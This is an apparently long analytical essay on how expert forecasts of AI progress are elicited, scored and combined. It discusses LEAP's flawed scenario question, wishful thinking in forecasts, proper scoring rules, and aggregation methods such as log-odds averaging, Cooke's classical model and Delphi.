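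Another critic showed how far one person's answers can diverge. An expert might have a 23% credence in rapid progress. She thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. Her probability of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases where the panel is wrong. If she instead thinks the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, her probability of a "rapid" verdict is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%.

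LEAP's actual question needs a different calculation, because it concerns the size of the vote. The critic imagined a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. The average number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3, or 37% of the panel. That is the best answer if the organisers score forecasts by squared error, as the critic says they do. If they used absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome of 13 people, or 23%, which matches her original credence only by coincidence. (The critic gave 35% and 20%, but these don't quite follow from his inputs.)

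The problem is worse for someone who has only the published figure and wants to recover the experts' credence. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would say "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share that would say it otherwise. An expert with credence *c* should answer *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, so *c* equals the answer minus *b*, divided by *a* minus *b*. An answer of 23% could then come from any of these beliefs:

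| Share saying "rapid" if it is | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't | Credence in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These figures come from treating the panel's average answer as one person's and combining the slow and moderate scenarios. Even so, they show that the mistake doesn't always exaggerate the credence in rapid progress. Nobody can tell which way to adjust the 23% without knowing what the experts thought of their fellow panellists.

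Some forecasters probably also did not answer the question as written. The description ran to three and a half pages, mostly about the scenarios, and did not repeat the question at the end. One forecaster on the panel, who had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard, later admitted that he had misread the question and thought he was giving the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. A footnote in the original report made a similar mistake, so the 23% may combine answers to at least three different questions.

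### The correction and what to ask instead

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to find the rapid scenario the closest match. The version released on 10 November still contains the old claim, so it matters which version a reader quotes. The description is now accurate, but it still can't show what the experts themselves believed about the pace of progress.

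The institute defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so there would be no agreed way to score a forecast of the scenario itself, whereas a forecast of the vote can be scored by counting the votes. A forecast of what other people will conclude is called a meta-prediction. Murphy added that the organisers can reward accurate answers if the question is scoreable.

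Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking him what his peers will say can still produce useful information. But one number isn't enough to separate his view of AI from his view of his peers. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely, or equally from someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

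Karger also said that the fault had little effect on the report's conclusions, since each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, because the scenario question was one of 18 and most of the others concerned specific quantities such as electricity use. But it was one of only a few questions about the general pace of AI, which many readers most want to know about.

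The critic who worked through the arithmetic suggested splitting the question into three. Experts would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. Finally, they would estimate what share of the panel will choose each scenario if that scenario is the one that occurs.

This is a clear improvement because it records the experts' credence directly and lets readers see how much they trust the panel. Only the second question is clearly scoreable, though the critic says the third is too. To score the third, someone would first have to decide which scenario had happened, which is the problem the organisers were trying to avoid.

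LEAP's later question about AGI is a simpler meta-prediction. Most of the panel either will or won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so nobody can confuse a share of votes with a probability. The answers still depend partly on how the panel will judge, but the detailed definition of AGI leaves less room for dispute than the three scenarios did. The organisers plan monthly surveys only through 2028, so if AGI arrives around 2050, the median expert's date, somebody will have to assemble a comparable panel to score the forecast.

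## Separating what forecasters hope from what they believe

Hopes can distort forecasts in three ways, even when the question is well worded. First, a wish can change the belief itself, which psychologists call desirability bias. A researcher who longs for new medicines may come to believe that powerful AI is close. Second, a researcher may misreport what she believes. If her employer is raising money, she might say AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 when she thinks the chance is 30%. Third, listeners may mistake an openly stated hope for a forecast.

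LEAP's paper seems to treat hopes as forecasts. Murphy and colleagues write that leaders of AI companies forecast systems that cure all diseases and supercharge economic growth by the 2030s. For the growth, they quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, but he called 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario—perhaps a goal to aim for". For the cures, they quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and thought that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". Neither quotation gives a date or a probability.

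Stavrova's *Social Perception of Forecasters* reports three experiments in which people assumed that a forecaster who thought an outcome likely also wanted it. A scientist who thinks dangerous AI is near may therefore have a reason to name a later date in public, so that people don't assume she wants it.

### Who gains from which forecast

A company leader who predicts fast progress will find it easier to attract investors, staff and customers. Fast forecasts can also invite regulation, but the incentive mostly favours early dates. Critics who have built a reputation on doubting AI have the opposite incentive, as do researchers whose rival approach will win more funding if the current one stalls.

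The direction of bias is harder to predict for people who fear fast progress. Many hope to be wrong, which could push their beliefs towards later dates. But an organisation that campaigns on the danger can raise money more easily if the danger seems close, which could push its public statements towards earlier dates. Nobody can separate the two effects by looking at a single published date.

An incentive also isn't evidence that anyone has responded to it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) describes a study of the 1932 US presidential election, in which 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would voters' backing the candidate they expected to win. The same problem affects Anthropic's survey of its staff, some of whom may have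 joined the company because they already expected fast progress.

Another complication is that company leaders can influence the outcomes they forecast. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is more likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore leave out studies in which people had real control over the outcome. A leader who wants AGI by 2030 can spend billions of dollars on it, so some of his extra optimism may be justified.

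That spending is also evidence of what he believes. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a set of informed bets by people with something to lose. But it is hard to infer a probability from such a bet, because a large enough payoff can make it worth taking even with a 20% chance of success.

### Experiments on wishful forecasts

To show that wishes change forecasts, experimenters have to vary what people want while holding everything else constant. The classic method uses a deck of cards, and participants know what share of the cards are marked. Drawing a marked card wins points in some rounds and loses points in others, and before each draw participants predict whether the card will be marked. When Irwin tried this with undergraduates in 1953, they expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

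Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of this kind, with 841 people, and found an odds ratio of 2.26. That is roughly equivalent to 40% of people predicting an outcome when they don't want it and 60% when they do. The effect vanished in nine samples where people gave a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Five samples in more natural settings showed a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

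Card games may leave unusually little room for wishful thinking, since the experimenter supplies the true odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, used real contests instead. They led participants to prefer one side in a basketball game or an endurance race, and showed them most of a close contest. Some participants then predicted who would win, while others judged who was more likely to win. Both questions offered the same two options and logically should get the same answer, but participants favoured their preferred side more strongly when asked for a prediction, apparently because they took the question as inviting a hunch.

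Experts can be inconsistent in the same way. Park and colleagues cite research on petroleum specialists, many of whom predicted that exploration wells would succeed even though they gave them less than a 30% chance. This is a good reason to ask AI forecasters for probabilities, as most surveys do, and to be wary of predictions made in interviews without them.

Small prizes in a laboratory can't produce the strong feelings people have about their careers or the fate of humanity. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied fans of American football. Each week of the 17-week season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game, and could earn up to $3.50 for accuracy. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks.

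These fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games. After controlling for team strength, bookmakers' forecasts and how well the fans knew each team, Massey and colleagues found that fans were about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers gave a team an even chance of winning, its fans picked it about 70% of the time.

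Over four months of results, the fans became better at telling which games their team would win, but remained just as biased in its favour. Knowledge may even make wishful thinking easier, because someone who knows more can find more reasons for the conclusion she wants. Long experience of AI therefore does not guarantee that an expert is free of desirability bias.

The fans may have picked their team out of loyalty, without believing it would win. To test this, Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Among fans whose favourite team was playing, 81.0% of those offered $5 picked it to win, compared with 75.7% of those offered $50, a difference small enough to be chance.

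Simmons and Massey also asked everyone how likely their predicted winner was to win, which result would surprise them more, how motivated they were to be accurate and whether they genuinely believed their prediction. Only 41% passed a strict test on all four questions. Within this group, the odds of picking the stronger team were still 3.9 times as high for neutral fans as for the weaker team's own fans, compared with 4.9 times in the whole sample. Most of the bias therefore looks sincere, though loyalty may explain a little of it. The follow-up questions could have missed some insincere predictions, because the money depended only on the prediction and a loyal fan could keep up the pretence without losing any.

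These results don't justify subtracting 16 points from every company leader's forecast. The fans chose winners, which is the format most prone to bias, and they had no influence over the games. On the other hand, they got a clear result every week. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect someone to check their answer, and a person forecasting AGI for 2050 has much less reason to expect that.

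### What is known about AI forecasters

Very little of this evidence comes from people who forecast AI. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) made one direct attempt to gather some, using 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies to test a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die, just in time to benefit them. The 2012 paper found no cluster of predictions around that point. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

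This counts against one kind of wishful thinking. It is much weaker evidence on whether wishes lead people to predict dates within their own lifetimes, since a 40-year-old who says "in 20 years" will expect to be alive then whatever her reasons. It also can't rule out a wish that shifts everyone's dates by a similar amount, such as AI researchers' desire for their field to succeed.

ESPAI provides some evidence about what researchers want. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how fast AI would have to advance worldwide in the following five years for them to feel most hopeful about humanity's prospects. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

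| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The researchers were almost evenly split, with 35% preferring slower progress and 39% preferring faster. If wishes moved each person's date for HLMI by five years in the direction they preferred, the average date would be only 0.2 years too early, because the two groups' shifts would nearly cancel out (0.39 × 5 − 0.35 × 5). Wishes about the pace are therefore unlikely to explain much of ESPAI's combined date unless they influence one side's forecasts far more than the other's. The shifts would not cancel out in this way on a panel made up entirely of company staff, or of people who campaign for a slowdown.

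The question measures only what respondents think would be best for humanity, and a researcher who favors slower progress for that reason may still want a breakthrough for her career. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes a common reason for wanting faster progress, the fear that a rival will get there first.

### Asking for hopes, reasons and names

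Asking forecasters what pace of progress they would prefer gives them a place to state their hopes, which may make them less likely to express them in their forecasts. This works best if the questions about preferred and expected pace use the same scale and period. AI Impacts asked for the preferred pace relative to the current speed, but measured the expected pace mostly by asking for milestone dates, so readers can't easily compare the two.

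Even with matching questions, a link between hopes and forecasts would be hard to interpret. If people who want a slowdown expect HLMI earlier, they may want a slowdown because HLMI seems close. Organisers could learn more by asking a random half of the panel about their hopes before they forecast and the other half afterwards. A difference between the two groups' forecasts would show that thinking about hopes changes the answers, but not which group's forecasts are more accurate.

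Written reasons let readers see what a forecast depends on. In LEAP's first three surveys, experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, an average of 92 per answer. If a forecaster cites a trend in benchmark scores, readers can check it, but a claim that society would never allow mass unemployment may be an expression of hope. However, people are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already want to believe, and experts have more knowledge to draw on when they do this.

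Anonymity mainly helps with shading. An engineer can give a late date without annoying her employer, and a well-known critic can give an early one without embarrassment. Anonymity doesn't correct beliefs that are already wishful, and it removes the fear of being publicly wrong, which may keep some forecasters careful. Organisers can partly address this by keeping names private but still scoring each person. Anonymity is also difficult to guarantee in a small group. LEAP has so few members from the largest AI companies that publishing their answers by company and job title could identify some of them.

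### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Paying people for accuracy is useful only if the payment formula makes honesty the best strategy. Such a formula is called a proper scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* and she reports *r*. She thinks there is a probability *p* that her score will be (1 − *r*)² and a probability 1 − *p* that it will be *r*². Her expected score is therefore:

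*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her report. The second is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

If a forecaster with a credence of 70% reports it honestly, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. If she fears the event and reports the 30% she hopes for, her expected score rises by 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.37. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses a version of the Brier score that is twice as large, which would give 0.42 and 0.74. The incentive to report honestly is the same, but readers need to know which version each study uses before they compare scores.

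A scoring formula can look just as reasonable and still reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely and said so would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% would reduce it to 0.30, so the forecaster would score better by claiming to be certain.

Proper scoring also works for quantiles. For a 25% quantile, the organisers can deduct 0.25 points for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 0.75 points for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.25 points per unit if the outcome is higher, and increases it by 0.75 points per unit if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be lower, so forecasters minimise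 their expected penalty by reporting the 25% quantile they believe.

The Brier score does little to discourage forecasters from shading their answers slightly, because the expected penalty is the square of the distortion. Suppose the organisers pay $100 multiplied by one minus the score. Our forecaster expects $79 for reporting her true belief of 70%, $78 for reporting 60% and $63 for reporting 30%. She loses only a dollar by moving her answer ten points, which is too little to deter a founder trying to raise a billion dollars.

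Organisers can also undermine a proper scoring rule by giving a prize only to the best forecaster. An honest, moderate forecast rarely comes first in a large field, so forecasters can improve their chances of winning by making an extreme one. A scoring rule may encourage people to think harder, but it doesn't stop them from sincerely believing what they want to be true. In Simmons and Massey's experiment, a tenfold increase in pay made little difference.

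### Questions that resolve too late

A forecaster who predicts HLMI by 2047 would have to wait more than 20 years for her Brier score. Organisers who want to reward her sooner have to compare her answer with other people's.

Reciprocal scoring is one way to separate what forecasters hope from what they believe. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group and is paid according to her accuracy. If she thinks the others are well informed and are trying just as hard, her own best estimate is a sensible guess at their median. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as all the forecasts are in.

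Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions with known answers, people rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. The researchers also used the method when they asked superforecasters to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save, but nobody could check those estimates directly. The first result is encouraging, but forecasters share far more evidence on short-term questions than on a question about 2047.

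The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. An expert who thinks an event is 60% likely, but expects the other group to say 30%, can expect to score best by reporting 30%. If everyone else's forecasts are skewed by the same hope, a forecaster who recognizes this will lose money by being honest. LEAP's scenario question had a related problem, since it also mixed people's views of AI with their views of their peers. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a simpler alternative that scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's combined forecast, but this also rewards agreement.

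The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is a scoring method meant to reward honest answers, even from people in the minority. Each respondent answers a question and estimates what share of the others will choose each answer. The organisers then give high scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

For example, suppose 40% of a panel says that HLMI will probably arrive by 2040, but everyone predicted that only 25% would say so. Those who said yes get the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or 0.47 points. Those who said no get the logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or −0.22, because their answer was less common than expected. Everyone then loses 0.05 points for the error in their prediction of the panel's answers. The totals are about 0.42 for yes and −0.28 for no, even though yes was the minority answer.

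This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately expects HLMI by 2040 will usually think that view is more common than her colleagues realise, so she should expect a truthful yes to be surprisingly popular and to score well. Prelec proved that honesty is the best response if everyone else is honest, the panel is large and its members start from the same background assumptions. AI experts may well not share those assumptions, since they disagree about what counts as relevant evidence.

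John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were by this measure. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Weaver and Prelec (2013) could check truthfulness more reliably, because they asked people which items on a list they recognised and had invented some of the items. People claimed to recognise fewer invented items when their truth serum scores determined their pay.

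Both studies suggest that the method reduces shading, though respondents may have been reacting to being told that their answers would be checked. Neither study asked for forecasts. The truth serum also doesn't separate wishful beliefs from sound ones when people report both honestly.

### Checking a public statement

None of these methods applies to an interview or a conference speech, where a reader has only the speaker's words and some idea of their interests. Suppose the head of an AI company says, "We'll have AGI by 2030." The reader can try to restate this as a probability of a defined event by a fixed date. If the rest of the interview doesn't make that possible, the remark may be a target or a hope, and it shouldn't go into a table of forecasts.

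If the leader's statement is a forecast, the reader can ask how likely he would be to make it without believing it. Suppose we start with a 30% credence that he believes AGI by 2030 is more likely than not. If he would say so 90% of the time when he believes it and 60% of the time when he doesn't, hearing him say it should raise our credence to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. Now suppose a prominent critic, for whom we also start at 30%, says the same thing. If she would say it 90% of the time when she believes it but only 5% of the time when she doesn't, our credence should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%.

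The same calculation applies in reverse when a critic predicts stagnation or a company leader admits to a delay. This calculation only estimates what the speaker believes, and the reader still has to judge whether that belief is well founded. The speaker's record of past forecasts is much more useful for that than their motive.

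## Combining many forecasts into one

The organisers need a rule for combining the answers into one figure. Suppose five people give an event credences of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Depending on which standard rule they use, the organisers could report the group's forecast as 3%, 10%, 15% or 25%. Each rule rests on a different assumption about why the five disagree.

### Why groups often beat their members

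In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for combining forecasts. Different people know different things, so a combined forecast can draw on more information than any one person has. People also make random errors of judgement, some of which cancel out when their forecasts are combined. Fewer errors cancel out when many forecasters make the same mistake.

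For the simple average, the benefit follows from an exact formula. With Brier scores, where lower is better:

score of the average forecast = average of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts

The average of the five credences is 25.4%. If the event doesn't happen, that forecast scores 0.065. The five individual forecasts score 0.149 on average, and the difference of 0.084 is their variance. Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

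Despite this guarantee, individual members can still beat the group on a single question. If the event does not happen, the people who said 2%, 5% and 10% all score better than the group, and the members' average is worse than the group's score mainly because the person who said 80% scores 0.64. If the event does happen, the people who said 30% and 80% beat the group. The group beats most of its members only over many questions, and only if different people are wrong on different questions. Even then, a few consistently better members may still beat it.

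### Four rules and one panel

The median of this panel is 10%. One extreme answer can't move it far, and the person who said 80% could switch to 99% without changing it at all. This is useful if extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as a misread question, but not if the person at 80% has noticed something important.

The mean is the sum of the credences divided by the number of people, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*, which gives 25%. It is the right answer for someone who thinks one member of the panel has judged the evidence correctly but has no idea which one. A few high forecasts can raise the mean considerably, but differences between very small probabilities barely change it. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 1% and 10%, so the mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, a tenfold change, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

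Averaging log-odds corrects this. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, *L*, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The analyst averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and 1.39. Their average is −1.70, which converts to a probability of 15%. In Adamczewski's example, this method gives 3.2% for the first pair of forecasts and 1.0% for the second.

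The method therefore gives extremely confident forecasters a lot of influence. If the person at 2% had said 0.01%, the panel's log-odds average would have fallen from 15% to 6%, and a single answer of 0% would have made it zero. The mean would have stayed at 25% in both cases.

Extremising pushes the combined forecast further from 50% by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than one. A factor of 2 turns −1.70 into −3.40, which is a probability of 3%. This can help when forecasters have different reasons for their answers. If five advisers each say 70% for five unrelated reasons, someone who knew all five reasons should be more than 70% confident, but no average of the five answers can exceed 70%.

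### Shared and private evidence

How far to extremise depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share. Suppose everyone starts from the same log-odds, *L*₀, and then learns something about the event. If they all learn the same thing and differ only through random errors in weighing it, averaging the log-odds removes much of the error and counts the evidence once. If each person learns something entirely separate, the analyst should add up all the changes from the starting point. One formula covers both cases and those in between:

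*L* = *L*₀ + *a*(average *L* − *L*₀)

Here *a* is 1 if the evidence is fully shared and equals the number of forecasters if it is entirely separate. Ordinary extremising is this formula with *L*₀ set to zero, which means that everyone started at 50%. The choice of starting point makes a very large difference for our panel:

| Starting point | Evidence fully shared (*a* = 1) | Partly shared (*a* = 2) | Entirely separate (*a* = 5) |
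|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 57% |

If the panel started at 50%, an average of 15% means its members have mostly found evidence against the event, so combining their evidence should push the forecast below 15%. If they started at 10%, they have on balance found evidence in favour, and combining it should push the forecast above 15%. Many questions about advanced AI have no agreed starting point, so an analyst who extremises a forecast of HLMI by 2035 may be moving it in the wrong direction.

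Taking the mean or the median doesn't add up evidence in this way. Taking the mean amounts to treating disagreement as doubt about which panel member has read the evidence correctly. The median works best if most members have interpreted largely the same evidence roughly correctly and those with extreme forecasts have not.

### Cooke's classical model

All these rules give each person equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in a 1991 book, gives more weight to people who have done well on similar questions. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest.

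The analyst compares the actual shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄, with the expected shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, using *I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* seed questions, *C* is approximately the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*.

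The model also gives more weight to precise forecasts. An information score, *K*, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. The expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *K*, or zero if *C* is below a chosen cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls in each of Anna's outer bins and four in each of her middle bins, so her calibration score *C* is about 0.83. Two fall in each of Ben's outer bins and three in each of his middle bins, so his is about 0.10. If Ben's information score is twice Anna's, their weights are in the ratio 0.20 to 0.83, and Anna gets about 80% of the total. An expert with four true values in each outer bin would have a calibration score of about five in a million, which no realistic information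 score could offset.

The argument for this model is that experts differ a great deal in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and their titles and citations don't show who does it well. But the model requires good seed questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* that the analyst needs many more of these questions when experts give probabilities of events than when they give quantiles. One yes-or-no outcome is very little evidence of whether 30% was a good forecast.

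LEAP already collects quantiles on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it could supply the seed questions for a panel on AI. But people who forecast next year's benchmark scores well may not be good at forecasting HLMI.

### How ESPAI averages its curves

The credences in the worked panel concern one event, but a forecast of when HLMI will arrive covers every future year. Each ESPAI respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points, choosing the two parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the fitted and stated probabilities. They then average everyone's fitted probabilities that HLMI will have arrived by each year. The headline date of 2047 is the year when this average reaches 50%, so it is neither the average nor the median of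 the dates people gave.

Averaging the dates would not work, because some respondents answer "never", which the analysts record as 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski reports that when respondents named the year by which full automation of labour would have a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was 784,000 years away. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because an answer of "never" counts as roughly 0% in any year of interest.

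In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, which changed several of these choices. He first replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that match all three points exactly. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor. Using the new curves hardly changed the combined result.

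Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a much larger effect. Suppose five people's curves in 2040 are at the five credences from the worked panel, with a mean of 25% and a median of 10%. By 2100 the curves might be at 20%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 98%, with a mean of 75% and a median of 90%. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and ends above it, which suggests less uncertainty about when the event will happen. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations he checked.

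He preferred the median because it gives the same answer whether the analyst combines probabilities or years, but he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. He couldn't use the log-odds average because, in almost every year, some curves were so close to 0% or 100% that they determined the result. When he replaced everything below 10% with 10%, and everything above 90% with 90%, he got roughly the same result as the mean. The mean therefore discards much of the difference between a 10% chance and a 1% chance, even though the survey asks half its respondents for the year when the chance reaches 10%.

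Adamczewski also merged the answers about HLMI and full automation, giving the two questions equal weight. These are the years in which each combined curve reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

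(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for full automation, slightly later than Adamczewski's figure for the same method.)

The 50% date of 2073 comes mostly from merging the questions. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his methods produced 50% dates very similar to the earlier ones. Using the median accounts for much of the narrowing of the gap between the 20% and 80% dates.

He merged the two dates because people tend to quote whichever one suits them. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. A merged figure makes such selection harder. But if respondents understood the two questions differently, 2073 isn't an answer to either one. The merged date is a reasonable headline only if the two separate dates appear next to it.

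The table also shows that the date for full automation is sensitive to small changes in people's probabilities. Between 2051 and 2110, the average probability rises by about half a percentage point a year, so a three-point change in people's probabilities moves the date by roughly six years. The same change moves the HLMI date by less than two years. The 48-year fall in the full automation date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may therefore reflect a fairly modest change in probabilities, although the fall was unlikely to be due to chance, at least among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities.

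None of these combined curves shows how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of individual answers, which in the merged data ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. The 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their curve is far narrower because it covers only uncertainty about the average. The band shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, even though respondents' views did not converge.

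### LEAP's pooled distributions

LEAP also fits a curve to each expert's answers and averages the curves. Murphy and colleagues call the result a pooled distribution and use it mainly to show the full range of expert opinion. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This is wider than the typical expert's own range of 9% to 28%, because it also includes disagreement between experts.

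A standard result, the law of total variance, separates the two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

On the work-hours question, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 484. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of that variance to uncertainty within forecasters and 47% to disagreement between them. The square roots of these two parts give a standard deviation of about 16 points for a typical expert's own forecast and about 15 points for the experts' mean forecasts. Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, the split is 49% within and 51% between, so a policymaker who consults only one expert would miss about half the variation.

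The share of variance due to disagreement between experts can rise or fall as the forecast date gets later. On work hours, it rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. On the percentage of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement's share falls from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040. These figures are approximate because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, and the organisers have to infer each expert's view of those from a few quantiles nearer the middle.

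Murphy and colleagues also warn that pooling may not produce the most accurate forecast. They cite work by Ranjan and Gneiting showing that even if every forecaster is well calibrated, the average of their forecasts is not. The average tends to be too cautious, because each person is unsure about things that somebody else on the panel knows. The same argument supports extremising.

LEAP uses medians for its headline forecasts of quantities, so one person who predicts an absurdly large number has little effect. It reports means for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios because medians might not add up to 100%. Suppose three panellists divide 100% between the scenarios as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%, while the means add up to 100%. However, means are more sensitive to a few high answers. The mean for LEAP's rapid scenario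 was 23%, compared with a median of 20%.

### Calculation and discussion

Organisers can ask the group to discuss their answers instead of combining them mathematically. Open discussion brings out evidence that only one person has, but it gives too much influence to senior, confident or talkative people. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts share evidence without giving those people too much influence. Experts answer anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator usually reports the median.

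Hanea and colleagues describe a newer version, the IDEA protocol, which adds direct discussion. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and reasons, discusses them and considers why the opposite outcome might occur. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so a member who isn't persuaded can still say so.

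The evidence on accuracy favours structured exchange over a simple average of separate answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999 and counted 12 comparisons in which it was more accurate than such an average, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how well Delphi works when experts forecast a new technology.

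Seeing other people's answers can also make forecasts less diverse without making them more accurate. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland, such as its crime figures. When they could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not shrink.

The formula for the average forecast's score explains how this can happen. Suppose our five forecasters discuss the event and revise their credences to 8%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 40%. The variance of their forecasts falls from 0.084 to 0.014, so the group's score improves only if the members' average score improves by more than 0.07. If the event doesn't happen, the members' average score improves by 0.102, so the group's score improves too. If the event does happen, the members' average score gets worse, and the lower variance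 makes the group's score worse still.

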